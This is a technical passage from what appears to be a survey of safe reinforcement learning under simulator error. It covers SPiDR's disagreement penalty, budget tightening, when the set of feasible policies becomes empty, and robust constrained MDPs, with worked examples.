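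$$e(s,a) \le C_1\, v(s,a) + k, \qquad k = \frac{C_4}{n} + \sqrt{C_3/n} + C_2\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε limits how far the real environment and each simulator may be from the average of the randomised simulators, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is large when the real environment often produces next states that are unlikely under the simulators.

The divergence is infinite if something can happen in reality but in none of the simulators. If the car skids 1% of the time on the real floor and 0.1% of the time in simulation, the divergence is about 0.014, but if no simulator can produce a skid, no finite ε is large enough. Assuming what As and colleagues call a mild gap therefore rules out the kind of structural error that makes a simulator dangerous.

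The theorem also assumes that, at every state and action, the ensemble's next states are on average at least some distance c₃ from their mean. The proof needs this minimum spread to turn a squared quantity into a bound on a distance, and the resulting constant is C₁ = 2/c₃. C₁ is 40 when c₃ is 0.05, and 400 when c₃ is 0.005.

As and colleagues argue that real systems are noisy enough to satisfy this condition. But c₃ refers to the simulated next states, so noise in the real system doesn't help unless the simulators reproduce it.

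The remaining assumption, a bounded state space, is reasonable for a car in an arena. But the constants also depend on the number of distinct states, and a robot's positions and speeds vary continuously. Even with only 1,000 states, SPiDR's ensembles are too small. With n = 8 and α = 0.05, the term √(C₃/n) is about 32 times the greatest possible distance between two states, so the inequality holds trivially.

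SPiDR's penalty includes only the term with v. Because the minimum spread keeps v at or above c₃², a large enough λ makes λv cover k as well. But how large λ must be depends on ε, the distance from reality, which nobody can measure in simulation. The theorem thus replaces one unknown error with another. In their conference slides, As and colleagues more modestly call ensemble disagreement "a good heuristic".

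### Simulators that agree and are wrong

Adding the same error to every simulator's prediction leaves the variance unchanged:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s_1 + b, \dots, s_n + b) = \mathrm{Var}(s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

If four simulators predict speeds of 1.49, 1.50, 1.50 and 1.51 m/s after braking, the variance is 0.00005 and the penalty at λ = 45 is about 0.002. The penalty would be the same if the real car were still moving at 1.9 m/s because its tyres had slipped. The safety theorem assumes that the penalty covers the true error, so its guarantee can fail here even though every calculation in training is correct.

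In SPiDR's cart-and-pole task, the penalty can be zero even when the simulators are wrong. The training simulators differed in the gear that scales the motor's force, but the pole's length varied only in the test. When the motor is off, the gear has no effect, so noise-free simulators all predict the same next state and the penalty is zero. A pole of a different length still falls differently with the motor off, so that prediction is wrong for the test poles whose length differs from the one used in training.

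Even so, the penalised policies met their constraints in this task and in the five other simulated ones. They also did so on both physical robots, in five trials per policy with the car and ten with the four-legged robot.

In the simulated race-car task, where every training simulator left out the tyre forces, SPiDR was the only one of the four methods tested that stayed within budget. This is probably because parameter errors and missing physics matter in the same situations. A fast car is both more sensitive to the throttle setting and more likely to skid. The penalty made the policies drive more slowly, so the cars depended less on the tyre forces.

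As and colleagues also compared the average penalty with the measured difference between training and test cost. The penalty was larger in all six tasks, though barely for the walking humanoid. This comparison covers the trained policies on average, but the guarantee holds only if the penalty is large enough for every policy that training might choose.

Disagreement is also an imperfect guide to error in models learned from data instead of written as physics equations. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested ensembles of a learned robot model over 100 predicted steps. Even when the members trained independently, the ensemble was overconfident by a factor of 5.2, and its error ranges contained the true outcome 15% of the time, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated model. Ensembles whose members shared part of their network did about twice as badly.

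*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that disagreement among five copies of a model had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the actual error on behaviour close to the training data, but only 0.03 on random behaviour. Disagreement was therefore uninformative where a designer would most need an estimate of the error. Randomised physics simulators don't learn from data and may behave differently, but the members of such an ensemble can also be wrong in the same way.

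Tangri and Calliess object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the particular policy in the particular real environment. The objection is fair because the guarantee takes the size of the simulator error as given, and the training loop never checks that size against the real environment.

### Tightening the budget instead

A simpler way to allow for simulator error is to leave the cost alone and train with a smaller budget:

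$$C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) \le d - m$$

This is budget tightening with a fixed margin m. If a policy's real cost exceeds its simulated cost by at most m, the policy is safe when it meets the tightened constraint.

Tangri and Calliess trained the safe starting policies for two of their benchmarks with tighter cost limits. They used a limit of 0.5 instead of 5 for a running robot and 1 instead of 8 for a navigation task.

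The idea is common in the theory of constrained reinforcement learning. Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, tighten the constraints so that the original ones hold despite an imprecise model. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) uses a margin to offset the training algorithm's own errors. The margin must be smaller than the amount by which some policy exceeds the original constraint's requirement.

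Tightening the constraint also suits methods that can bound the total excess cost. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) bounds the real cost by d plus a constant times the error in its estimate of the real environment's properties. Lowering the training budget by this extra term would bring the bound back to d.

A margin of m is equivalent to a penalty of m(1 − γ) on every step, because the discounted sum of that penalty is m. With m = 5 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.05 per step, whether the car is skidding through a corner or standing still. The total penalty is therefore the same for every policy, regardless of which states the policy visits.

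A fixed margin can reject safe policies. Suppose the budget is 10 and the car has two routes. The slow one has a simulated cost of 6 and a possible simulator error of 0.5. The fast one has a simulated cost of 3 and a possible error of 6. Both routes are safe, and an exact penalty accepts both, since their totals are 6.5 and 9. A fixed margin has to cover the larger error, because the designer doesn't know which route training will choose. That margin of 6 lowers the budget to 4, which rules out the slow route even though its simulated cost is more reliable than the fast route's. As and colleagues criticize "uniform pessimism" for the same reason. In their test on the real race car, tightening the budget alone didn't keep the policy within budget.

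A fixed margin, unlike ensemble variance, can cover an error that all the simulators share, because it doesn't depend on whether they disagree. A margin of 5 covers any excess cost up to 5.

The theorem behind SPiDR's variance estimate in fact calls for both methods. Its term k is the same at every state and action, so the penalty for it adds up to a fixed amount over the run, which moves to the other side of the constraint:

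$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c_t + \lambda\, v(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] \le d - \frac{\gamma L_C\, k}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \lambda = \gamma L_C C_1$$

The left side is SPiDR's penalised cost, and the right side is a tightened budget. With L_C = 5 per metre and γ = 0.99, a k of 1 mm requires a margin of about 0.5. A k of 1 cm requires about 5, half of a budget of 10.

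## How the set of safe policies shrinks and when it becomes empty

Subtracting a margin of 5 from a cost budget of 10 limits policies to a simulated cost of 5. A useful policy may still meet this limit, but if the lowest simulated cost any policy can reach is 6, none does. Whether any policy meets the limit depends only on that lowest cost, not on the reward or on which policy training returns.

### The minimum achievable cost

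The minimum achievable cost of a problem is

$$C^{\min} = \min_{\pi\in\Pi} C(\pi)$$

The feasible set is empty exactly when the minimum cost C^min exceeds the budget d. A policy that reaches C^min is feasible if C^min ≤ d, and otherwise every policy is over the budget. The simulated, penalised and real problems each have their own C^min.

The difference d − C^min is the feasibility margin. Tightening the budget by m empties the set once m exceeds this margin. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tighten a constraint this way during learning in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), and they point out that the tightened problem may have no solution.

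The reward doesn't affect whether the set is empty, so a designer can test for emptiness by training a policy only to keep its cost low. If the policy's cost is within the budget, the set is not empty. If the cost is over the budget, either the set is empty or the training failed to find a safe policy. Yang and colleagues trace unmet constraints to two causes, imperfect solving and improper constraint design. Longer training can fix only the first.

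To prove that the set is empty, the designer needs a lower bound on the cost of every policy at once. One way to get it is to find a bounded function W of the state that satisfies

$$W(s) \le c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[W(s')] \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Applying this inequality at each step of a run shows that W at the starting state is at most the expected cost of the first t steps plus γ^t times the expected W at step t. The last term vanishes as t grows, so no policy can have an expected cost below the average of W over the starting states. If that average is more than d, the feasible set is empty. With several randomised simulators, the designer can find such a function for each one and average the bounds.

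### The critical penalty weight

Let V(π) be the total discounted disagreement that a policy accumulates in simulation (not to be confused with the remaining cost V(s) at a state):

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, v(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad C_{\text{pen}}(\pi) = C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \lambda V(\pi)$$

V(π) is never negative, so raising λ never lowers a policy's penalised cost. If F(λ) is the penalised feasible set at weight λ, then

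$$F(\lambda_2) \subseteq F(\lambda_1) \subseteq F(0) \quad \text{whenever } \lambda_2 \ge \lambda_1 \ge 0$$

The sets of safe policies are nested, so a policy excluded at one value of the weight λ is also excluded at every higher value. This holds only if nothing else changes. Widening the range of the randomised parameters also changes the simulated cost, and policies that failed the constraint before may then satisfy it.

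A policy with positive disagreement drops out when λ exceeds (d − C_sim(π))/V(π), its remaining budget per unit of disagreement. The set is empty once the last policy has gone, so the critical weight is

$$\lambda^* = \max_{\pi}\, \frac{d - C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)}{V(\pi)}$$

As long as some policy meets the simulated constraint, the penalised set is non-empty for λ up to λ* and empty above it. Choosing at random between two policies can't raise the maximum ratio, because the mixture's ratio lies between theirs. If some policy within the budget has no disagreement, the set never becomes empty, so there is no critical weight.

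In the earlier example of two routes, the budget is 10. The slow route has a simulated cost of 6 and a possible error of 0.5, and the fast route has a simulated cost of 3 and a possible error of 6. Suppose V equals these errors, so that λ = 1 gives the exact penalty. The fast route then exceeds the budget when λ is above 7/6, or about 1.17, and the slow route exceeds it when λ is above 4/0.5 = 8, so the designer could overstate the error eightfold and still have a safe policy left.

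A designer can find λ* by repeating the cost-only training, using the ratio of each policy found as the next λ. At λ = 0, the fast route has the lowest penalised cost, and its ratio is 1.17. At λ = 1.17, the slow route has a penalised cost of 6.6, compared with 10 for the fast route, and its ratio is 8. At λ = 8, the slow route still has the lowest penalised cost, which is exactly 10, so the search ends with λ* = 8.

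As and colleagues instead estimate the typical size of v during training and set λ so that an average step has a penalty of about 1, roughly the largest ordinary cost of a step. They then lower λ over successive trials on the real system until the measured cost is close to the budget. At the initial λ, with γ = 0.99, a policy with average disagreement at every step would have a total penalty of about 100. If the budget is 10, only policies with less than a tenth of the average disagreement can meet it.

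On the IcyLake grid, this rule gave a weight of 120, at which two steps with the average penalty already exceed the cost limit of 1.4. Tangri and Calliess therefore had to start from a smaller weight. They kept only weights at which some policy could meet the penalised limit in simulation. The highest of these was 10, so the critical weight lies between 10 and 120.

For the simulated running robot, which has a limit of 5, the same rule gave a weight of 7, and that weight passed. This is probably because the robot's simulators differed in motor strength, which has little effect if the robot barely uses its motors. On the frozen grid, the simulators differed in the probability that a move succeeds, so the agent can hardly act without causing disagreement between them.

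### Which policies drop out first

The order in which policies drop out depends on both their unused budget and their disagreement. The fast route dropped out first, although its simulated cost was half that of the slow one. A policy with no unused budget drops out at any positive λ, unless its disagreement is zero. The policy with the highest simulated reward is usually one of these, since extra reward tends to bring extra cost.

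For a small λ, the loss of reward is easy to estimate. Let π* be the best policy in the simulated problem and ν the Lagrange multiplier there, which measures how much reward one more unit of budget would bring. The penalty uses up λV(π*) of the budget, so the best achievable reward in simulation falls by about

$$\Delta J \approx \nu\,\lambda\, V(\pi^*)$$

If a unit of budget is worth 2 units of reward and the penalty on π* totals 0.5, the loss is about 1 unit of reward. The approximation fails for large penalties, because the best remaining policy may behave quite differently from π*.

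The penalty excludes some policies that are safe in reality, because it depends on how uncertain the next state is, not on whether that uncertainty could cause harm. Suppose a fast route begins with 40 steps across open floor, where the simulated position is off by 4 cm per step. Moving the car by a metre there changes its remaining cost by only 0.1, because no obstacle is near. But the penalty uses the same Lipschitz constant L_C everywhere, and L_C is the largest such change anywhere, say 5 beside an obstacle.

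With γ = 0.99, the penalty on those 40 steps is about 6.6, while the errors can make the real cost differ from the simulated cost by at most about 0.13. If the simulated cost is 5 and the simulators are exact on the rest of the route, the penalised cost is 11.6, which exceeds a budget of 10 even though the policy's real cost is at most about 5.1.

In some tasks, the states with the most reward also have the most disagreement between simulators. For a cart that has to swing a pole upright, As and colleagues mapped this disagreement, v. It generally grew with the force of the motor, and whenever the motor was on, it was highest near the upright position. The pole is unstable there, so small differences between simulators matter most, but the policy has to bring the pole there to succeed.

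A policy that leaves the motor off has no disagreement in noise-free simulators and, if the cart starts within its limits, no cost. The feasible set for this task is therefore never empty, however large λ is, but a large enough λ leaves only policies that hardly move the pole. To check whether a useful policy remains, the designer can take the maximum in the formula for λ* only over policies that reach some minimum reward.

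In a related task, where the policy has to keep the pole balanced, As and colleagues tried weights up to 0.95 and several ranges of motor strength. A weight of 0.6 kept the policies within the constraint for every range, but reduced reward by an amount that depended on the range. They acknowledge that any penalty shrinks the feasible set, which may lead a policy to avoid high-reward regions that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

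### A problem with two actions

The two-action problem from As and colleagues, in which ordinary domain randomisation leads to an unsafe policy, is small enough to work out every feasible set. The machine chooses once, at the start, between a bold action and a cautious one. It then stays forever in either a costly state, with a cost of 1 and a reward of 1 at every step, or a free state with no cost, so more reward always means more cost. All the simulators are identical.

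The construction works for any gap ε between simulation and reality up to 1/4. With a gap of 0.1, the bold action leads to the costly state with probability 0.6 in simulation and 0.7 in reality, and the cautious action with probability 0.5 in simulation and 0.6 in reality. If γ = 0.9, entering the costly state after one step has a discounted cost of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. The expected costs are therefore:

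| Action | Simulated cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Cautious | 4.5 | 5.4 |

A policy can also choose between the actions at random. If it chooses the bold action with probability q, its cost is 4.5 + 0.9q in simulation and 5.4 + 0.9q in reality.

With a budget of 5.85, a policy is safe in reality if it takes the bold action at most half the time. With a budget of 5.4, which As and colleagues use, only the policy that always takes the cautious action is safe in reality. But the bold action has a simulated cost of 5.4, so it meets the simulated constraint, and training selects it because it has the highest reward. With a budget of 5.0, no policy is safe in reality, but any policy that takes the bold action at most 5/9 of the time still meets the simulated constraint.

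The exact penalty corrects all three cases. The remaining cost is 10 in the costly state and 0 in the free state, and the two states are one unit apart, so L_C = 10. The simulators are inaccurate only at the first step, where the Wasserstein error is 0.1. The penalty is therefore applied once and is 0.9 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.9. This makes the penalised cost 5.4 + 0.9q, which equals the real cost.

If the designer assumes a gap of 0.15 instead, the penalty is 1.35 and the penalised cost is 5.85 + 0.9q. These are the policies that each constraint accepts:

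| Budget | Simulated problem | Real problem | Penalised, gap 0.1 | Penalised, gap 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.85 | All | Bold at most 1/2 of the time | Bold at most 1/2 of the time | Cautious only |
| 5.4 | All | Cautious only | Cautious only | None |
| 5.0 | Bold at most 5/9 of the time | None | None | None |

At a budget of 5.4, overstating the gap by 0.05 makes the penalised set empty even though a safe action exists. The real feasibility margin is zero at this budget, so any overestimate causes a false alarm. With a budget of 5.85, the designer can assume a gap of up to 0.15 before the set becomes empty.

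The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the printed penalty has a much worse effect. Applied to these ordinary discounted costs, it raises the penalty from 0.9 to 9 and the penalised cost of the cautious action to 13.5. No policy in this problem can cost more than 9, even if it enters the costly state every time. Every policy therefore actually meets a budget of 9, but the penalised set is empty for every budget below 13.5.

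SPiDR's variance estimate gives the cautious action a slightly larger penalty than the bold one, even though the cautious action is safer. The simulators are identical, so their predictions differ only by chance. If the costly and free states are at positions 1 and 2, the variance in a large ensemble is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the bold action and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the cautious one.

A suitable λ can still exist. With a budget of 5.85, any λ from about 3.67 to 5.4 excludes every unsafe policy and keeps the set non-empty. With a budget of 5.4, only λ = 3.6 works, because the set includes some unsafe mixtures at any lower λ and is empty at any higher one. With a budget of 5.0, the set should be empty, but it still contains some policies for λ up to 2. The designer can use simulation alone to compute when the set becomes empty, but needs the real probabilities to find the lowest safe λ.

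### What simulation can settle

An empty penalised set may be a false alarm or a correct refusal. The designer can sometimes tell which by using the cost bound in the other direction too. If B(π) is a valid bound on the difference between a policy's simulated and real costs, then

$$\min_\pi\big[C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - B(\pi)\big] \;\le\; \min_\pi C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \min_\pi\big[C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + B(\pi)\big]$$

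The right-hand side is the minimum cost with the error added as a penalty. On the left, the designer subtracts the error instead, which gives the lowest real cost that the bound allows. Comparing both with the budget gives three possible results:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The minimum with the error added is at most d | A safe policy exists, and the policy that reaches this minimum is one |
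| The minimum with the error subtracted is more than d | No safe policy exists |
| Neither | The simulator and the bound cannot decide |

In the two-action problem with a gap of at most 0.1, the bound is 0.9 for every policy. The two minimums are 3.6 and 5.4, so a safe policy exists for any budget of 5.4 or more, and none exists for a budget below 3.6. For budgets in between, the bound doesn't determine whether a safe policy exists.

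A budget of 5.0 is in the undecided range. The real problem described above has no safe policy at that budget. But if the cautious action led to the costly state with a real probability of 0.4, which is also within 0.1 of the simulated 0.5, its real cost would be 3.6 and it would be safe. Both cases are consistent with the same simulator and the same bound, so no analysis of simulated data can distinguish them.

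If the designer can guarantee only that the gap is at most 0.15, the undecided range grows to budgets from 3.15 up to 5.85. This range includes 5.4, where a tighter bound would have proved the cautious action safe. Tightening the bound can therefore settle the question even if the simulator doesn't change.

Loose bounds can't settle whether almost any given policy is safe. On IcyLake, even the tighter general bound, about 94, is too large to certify any policy as safe. Subtracting it from any realistic simulated cost gives a negative number, so the bound can't show that no safe policy exists either.

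Both conclusive results also depend on a correct bound. If B is too small, the designer may wrongly conclude that a safe policy exists or that none does.

The same three outcomes appear in work on decision support. *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) studies policies that recommend several acceptable actions at each decision, such as several treatments for high blood pressure. The limit is on lost reward instead of safety cost, and it must hold for every plausible model of the patient. The procedure ends with a certified policy, a certificate of infeasibility, or an unresolved case with bounds on the loss.

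### A floor under the penalised cost

If the simulators disagree everywhere, even the most careful policy pays a penalty. Suppose that λv(s,a) is at least b at every state and action. Ordinary costs are never negative, so for every policy

$$C_{\text{pen}}(\pi) \ge \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, b = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

This is the simplest case of the function W, with the same value b/(1 − γ) in every state. The penalised set is empty for any budget below that value, which is 5 when γ = 0.99 and b = 0.05.

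A budget of zero is then infeasible for any positive b. Designers may well want a zero budget, for example if a robot must never touch a person. A policy that never touches anyone meets this budget in the simulated problem, but no policy meets it in the penalised problem, however safe the robot is.

SPiDR's theory implies a floor of this kind. The minimum spread c₃ that its theorem assumes keeps v at or above c₃², and the theorem's weight is λ = 2γL_C/c₃. Together these give

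$$b = 2\gamma L_C\, c_3, \qquad C_{\text{pen}}(\pi) \ge \frac{2\gamma L_C\, c_3}{1-\gamma}$$

With L_C = 5 per metre, γ = 0.99 and a minimum spread of 1 cm, the floor is 9.9, which leaves only 0.1 of a budget of 10. With a minimum spread of 5 cm, the floor is 49.5, which exceeds the budget. The theorem's constant term k would raise both figures.

Assuming a smaller minimum spread lowers the floor but raises λ. If c₃ is 1 mm, the floor falls to 0.99, but each step where the predictions have a spread of 1 cm adds a penalty of 0.99. Eleven such steps at the start of a run exceed a budget of 10. As and colleagues assume that the spread never vanishes and that the penalised problem has a solution. If the designer uses the theorem's weight, both assumptions can hold only when the budget is above the floor.

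The floor affects even the parked car, which has no ordinary cost. In noise-free simulators, the car stays still in every copy, so it has no penalty either. If the simulators include noise, as the minimum-spread assumption requires for otherwise predictable systems, their predictions differ even for a parked car. With λ = 45, γ = 0.99 and a budget of 10, the parked car stays within the budget only if its average variance per step is at most 0.0022.

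A certificate can rule out every policy because of how it measures uncertainty, rather than because of the task. Song and Marrero's simpler test compares the best value achievable under any plausible model with the worst value of the recommended actions under any plausible model, and the two models can differ. They prove that no policy can pass if the permitted loss is smaller than the difference between the highest and lowest optimal values across the models.

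They illustrate the problem with a case in which every state has only one available action. The true loss is zero because there is no better action to take, but the simpler test can still give a positive loss. A test that keeps more of the comparison within the same model gives zero. A similar fix might work for the minimum penalty that noise creates in SPiDR. If every ensemble member used the same random numbers, identical simulators would make identical predictions and the parked car would have no penalty. But this would also violate the theorem's minimum-spread assumption.

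Knowing a safe policy in advance doesn't prevent an empty set either. Liu and colleagues study a learner that collects real data and adds a penalty for uncertainty to its estimated costs. At the start, the penalty on a single untried action is larger than the highest possible cost of a whole episode, so no policy passes, not even the known safe one.

The algorithm runs the known policy anyway, until that policy's penalised cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. If the true cost is 4 and the budget is 10, the threshold is 7. The known policy is then in the penalised set, and the learner can start choosing among the policies in that set. The penalty for each action is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the learner has tried it, so halving the penalty takes four times as much data.

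## One policy for many possible real worlds

A penalty treats simulator error as an extra cost at each step. The designer can instead list the worlds that might turn out to be real, such as one race track for each plausible floor friction, and require a single policy to be safe in all of them. This list is the uncertainty set, written U, and the constraint limits the cost in its worst world:

$$C_{\text{rob}}(\pi) = \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} C_P(\pi) \le d$$

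P stands for one world's next-state probabilities, and C_P(π) is the cost of policy π in that world. The problem of maximising the worst-case reward under this constraint is called a robust constrained Markov decision process, or robust CMDP. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) defines it for finite and infinite sets of worlds and assumes that some policy is feasible.

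A feasible policy has to meet the budget in every world, so the robust feasible set is the intersection of the worlds' individual feasible sets. It is empty when the minimum achievable worst-case cost exceeds the budget. That minimum is at least as high as the lowest cost achievable in the hardest single world:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} C_P(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\min_{\pi} C_P(\pi)$$

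Every possible world can have a safe policy even if no single policy is safe in all of them. This happens when the safety budget is at least the lowest cost achievable in each world, but below every policy's highest cost across the worlds.

The robust constraint is never stricter than a penalty that covers the same worlds. If a policy's penalised cost is at least its cost in each world, it is also at least its cost in the worst one. In the earlier two-action problem, the exact penalty gives the same cost as the worst case. In general the penalised cost is higher, because the penalty adds up errors that may never occur together in one world.

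### Two worlds that need opposite actions

Suppose a car's steering pulls to one side, and the designer doesn't know which. At every step, the car has to steer against the pull. If it steers the wrong way, a wheel crosses the edge of the track at a cost of 1, and the car returns to the centre. Let γ = 0.9 and the cost budget be 4. In each world, the policy that always steers against the pull has zero cost.

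The state is the same at every step, so a policy that uses only the current state must steer left with some fixed probability q. Its cost is 10(1 − q) if left is correct and 10q if right is correct. To meet the budget, q must be at least 0.6 in the first world and at most 0.4 in the second. No q satisfies both conditions, so the robust feasible set is empty. The worst-case cost is lowest at q = 0.5, where the cost is 5 in each world.

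Varying q over time doesn't help. At each step, the probabilities of a mistake in the two worlds add up to 1, so the two total costs add up to 10 and one of them is at least 5. This is true of any policy that ignores the results of its earlier actions.

A policy with memory can steer in a random direction at the first step, observe whether a wheel crosses the edge, and steer correctly from then on. It has a 50% chance of making one mistake, so its expected cost is 0.5 in both worlds. Whether the feasible set is empty therefore depends on which policies the designer allows.

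In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) distinguishes three kinds of policy. Stationary policies use only the current state, Markov policies may also use the time step, and history-dependent policies may use all earlier states and actions. He warns that history-dependent policies can be hard to store and deploy, but the car needs to remember only the side on which it made or avoided a mistake.

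Memory helps here because the pull stays the same for the whole run. If it could change at every step, the policy could learn nothing about the next mistake from the first, and the best guaranteed cost would be 5 again.

### Rectangular uncertainty sets

Many robust algorithms require the uncertainty to be independent across state-action pairs. An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if it contains every combination of the next-state probabilities possible at each pair, as if an opponent, usually called "nature", chose the probabilities for each pair separately. In the weaker s-rectangular form, nature chooses separately for each state, but its choices for the actions within a state can depend on each other.

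The designer in the steering example considers two worlds possible. The (s,a)-rectangular version of that set has four, because whether steering left works can vary independently of whether steering right works. In one of the added worlds neither direction works, so every policy has a cost of 10, with or without memory. That world, which the designer did not consider possible, makes the feasible set empty for any budget below 10. The s-rectangular version keeps the two actions linked and adds no worlds.

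Similarly, a real floor may be slippery or not, but an (s,a)-rectangular set can also include one that is slippery only when the car brakes. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) makes a related objection to planning against an opponent at all. The wind around a drone doesn't depend on the drone's policy, so preparing only for the worst wind can be too cautious.

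Designers accept the extra worlds because they make the problem much easier to compute. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the lowest worst-case cost W(s) from each state satisfies

$$W(s) = \min_{a}\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,W(s')\Big]$$

where U_{s,a} contains the possible next-state probabilities for that state and action. Applying this equation repeatedly gives W, and its average over the starting states is the minimum achievable worst-case cost. For a single constraint, comparing that average with the budget settles whether the feasible set is empty.

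The equation also implies that if every world in an (s,a)-rectangular set has a safe policy, one policy is safe in all of them. For each state and action, take the probabilities that reach the maximum in the equation. Together they form one world, which belongs to U because U contains every combination, and the lowest possible cost in that world is also W. Enlarging the set removes the steering conflict only because the larger set includes a world where no policy is safe.

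Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a given policy can be hard. According to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023), this problem is strongly NP-hard for general uncertainty sets defined by linear inequalities, so no known algorithm can solve every instance in a reasonable time as the problem grows.

A short list of worlds avoids that difficulty, since the designer can evaluate the policy in each one. Finding a good policy can still be NP-hard, as Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list. They turn each condition into a world and each variable into a state where the policy picks true or false. At γ = 0.9, the lowest worst-case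 cost of a stationary policy is 0 if all the conditions can be satisfied together and at least 3.6 if they can't. A general method for deciding whether a budget of 3 is feasible would therefore solve 3-SAT.

As in the steering example, two worlds in this construction can require opposite actions in the same state. A policy that remembers which condition it has to satisfy has no cost in any world, so the proof shows that the problem is hard for policies without memory, but not for policies in general.

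Kitamura and colleagues also prove that with many constraints, deciding whether a feasible stationary policy exists is NP-hard, even for (s,a)-rectangular sets. The simple test with W works only when there is a single constraint, because different constraints can have different worst worlds.

### What memory adds in rectangular sets

When the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular and there is one constraint, giving a policy memory can't lower the minimum worst-case cost, but it can raise the reward. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, prove that policies using only the current state can be strictly worse than policies with memory.

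In a version of their example, a robot makes a trip in two legs. A fast leg has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while a slow leg has a reward and cost of 0. The first leg is fast with some probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the policy chooses the speed of the second. The cost budget is 1, with no discounting.

A policy with memory can go slowly after a fast leg and fast after a slow one, which gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 on every trip. A policy without memory goes slowly on the second leg with some fixed probability q. Its worst-case cost is 0.6 + (1 − q), so q must be at least 0.6 to satisfy the constraint. Its worst-case reward is 0.4 + (1 − q), which is then at most 0.8. Both kinds of policy can satisfy the constraint, but the one without memory gets at least a fifth less reward in the worst case.

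Ganguly and Ghosh give the policy this memory by adding the remaining budget to the state. They then have to specify whether nature can observe that budget. In another of their examples, a policy exactly meets its limit if nature fixes the probabilities before the run, but misses it if nature can adjust them to the remaining budget. Their algorithm, Robust Constrained Value Iteration (RCVI), assumes nature can make these adjustments, so its guarantee also covers a world where the probabilities are fixed.

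They tested RCVI on a swimmer moving between six islands, with a cost budget of 4.5. In a perturbed test, RCVI's average cost was 4.4, while four methods without this memory had costs between 6.0 and 11.5. They chose the budget so that the other methods would fail, and they attribute the failure to the lack of memory.

The theory doesn't support that explanation. The uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular and there is one constraint, so if RCVI's policy meets the budget in the worst case, some Markov policy does too. The other methods may have failed to find such a policy, or may have ignored the time step. All the methods stayed within the limit when the budget was 7.

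### Different worst worlds for reward and cost

On the two-leg trip, the worst world for cost is the one with the most fast first legs, and the worst world for reward is the one with the fewest. This causes trouble for the Lagrangian method, because each term of its objective now has its own worst case:

$$L(\pi,\nu) = \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J_P(\pi) - \nu\Big(\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} C_P(\pi) - d\Big)$$

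With a single world, this is ordinary reinforcement learning in which each step's reward is r − νc. The best value of the Lagrangian problem then equals the best reward of any feasible policy, a property called strong duality. A strictly feasible policy, meaning one whose cost is below the budget, also limits how large the multiplier can be:

$$\nu^* \le \frac{J^* - J(\bar\pi)}{d - C(\bar\pi)}$$

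Here J* is the best feasible reward and π̄ is the strictly feasible policy. If π̄ is 2 under budget and its reward is 10 below J*, then ν* is at most 5.

With several worlds, the two terms of L can come from different worlds, so no single reward function combines them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that strong duality can then fail. Its example amounts to a robot that receives a reward of 1 for each step at work but must also spend some time charging. At each step at work, the robot can stay or try to reach the charger, and each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. If it succeeds, it charges for one step and then returns to work. Successful attempts increase charging time and reduce time at work, so the highest probability is the worst case for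 reward and the lowest is the worst case for charging.

With γ = 0.5 and a required discounted charging time of 0.1, the best stationary policy tries to charge 42% of the time and has a worst-case reward of 1.727. The Lagrangian problem has a best value of 1.755. Neither of its two solutions at the optimal multiplier is the best policy, because never charging breaks the constraint and always trying to charge has a reward of only 1.455. The robot could reach 1.755 by choosing between these two at random at the start and keeping to its choice, but that also requires memory.

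Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap of 21/22, but they calculate it for a required charging time of 1. No policy can meet that requirement, because even a robot whose attempts always succeed has a discounted charging time of at most 2/3. Their theorem still holds because the gap is positive at feasible requirements, but with these probabilities and this γ, the gap at those requirements is at most about 0.03.

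Training can also get stuck before it reaches the Lagrangian optimum. Kitamura and colleagues construct a two-world problem in which one change to the policy improves the objective in one world and worsens the constraint in the other. Every small change from a certain policy makes the combined objective worse, even though a very different policy is better by at least 1.7 at γ = 0.9.

### Methods without a multiplier

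The epigraph form avoids adding reward and cost together. It sets a reward target y and asks whether some policy can reach the target within budget:

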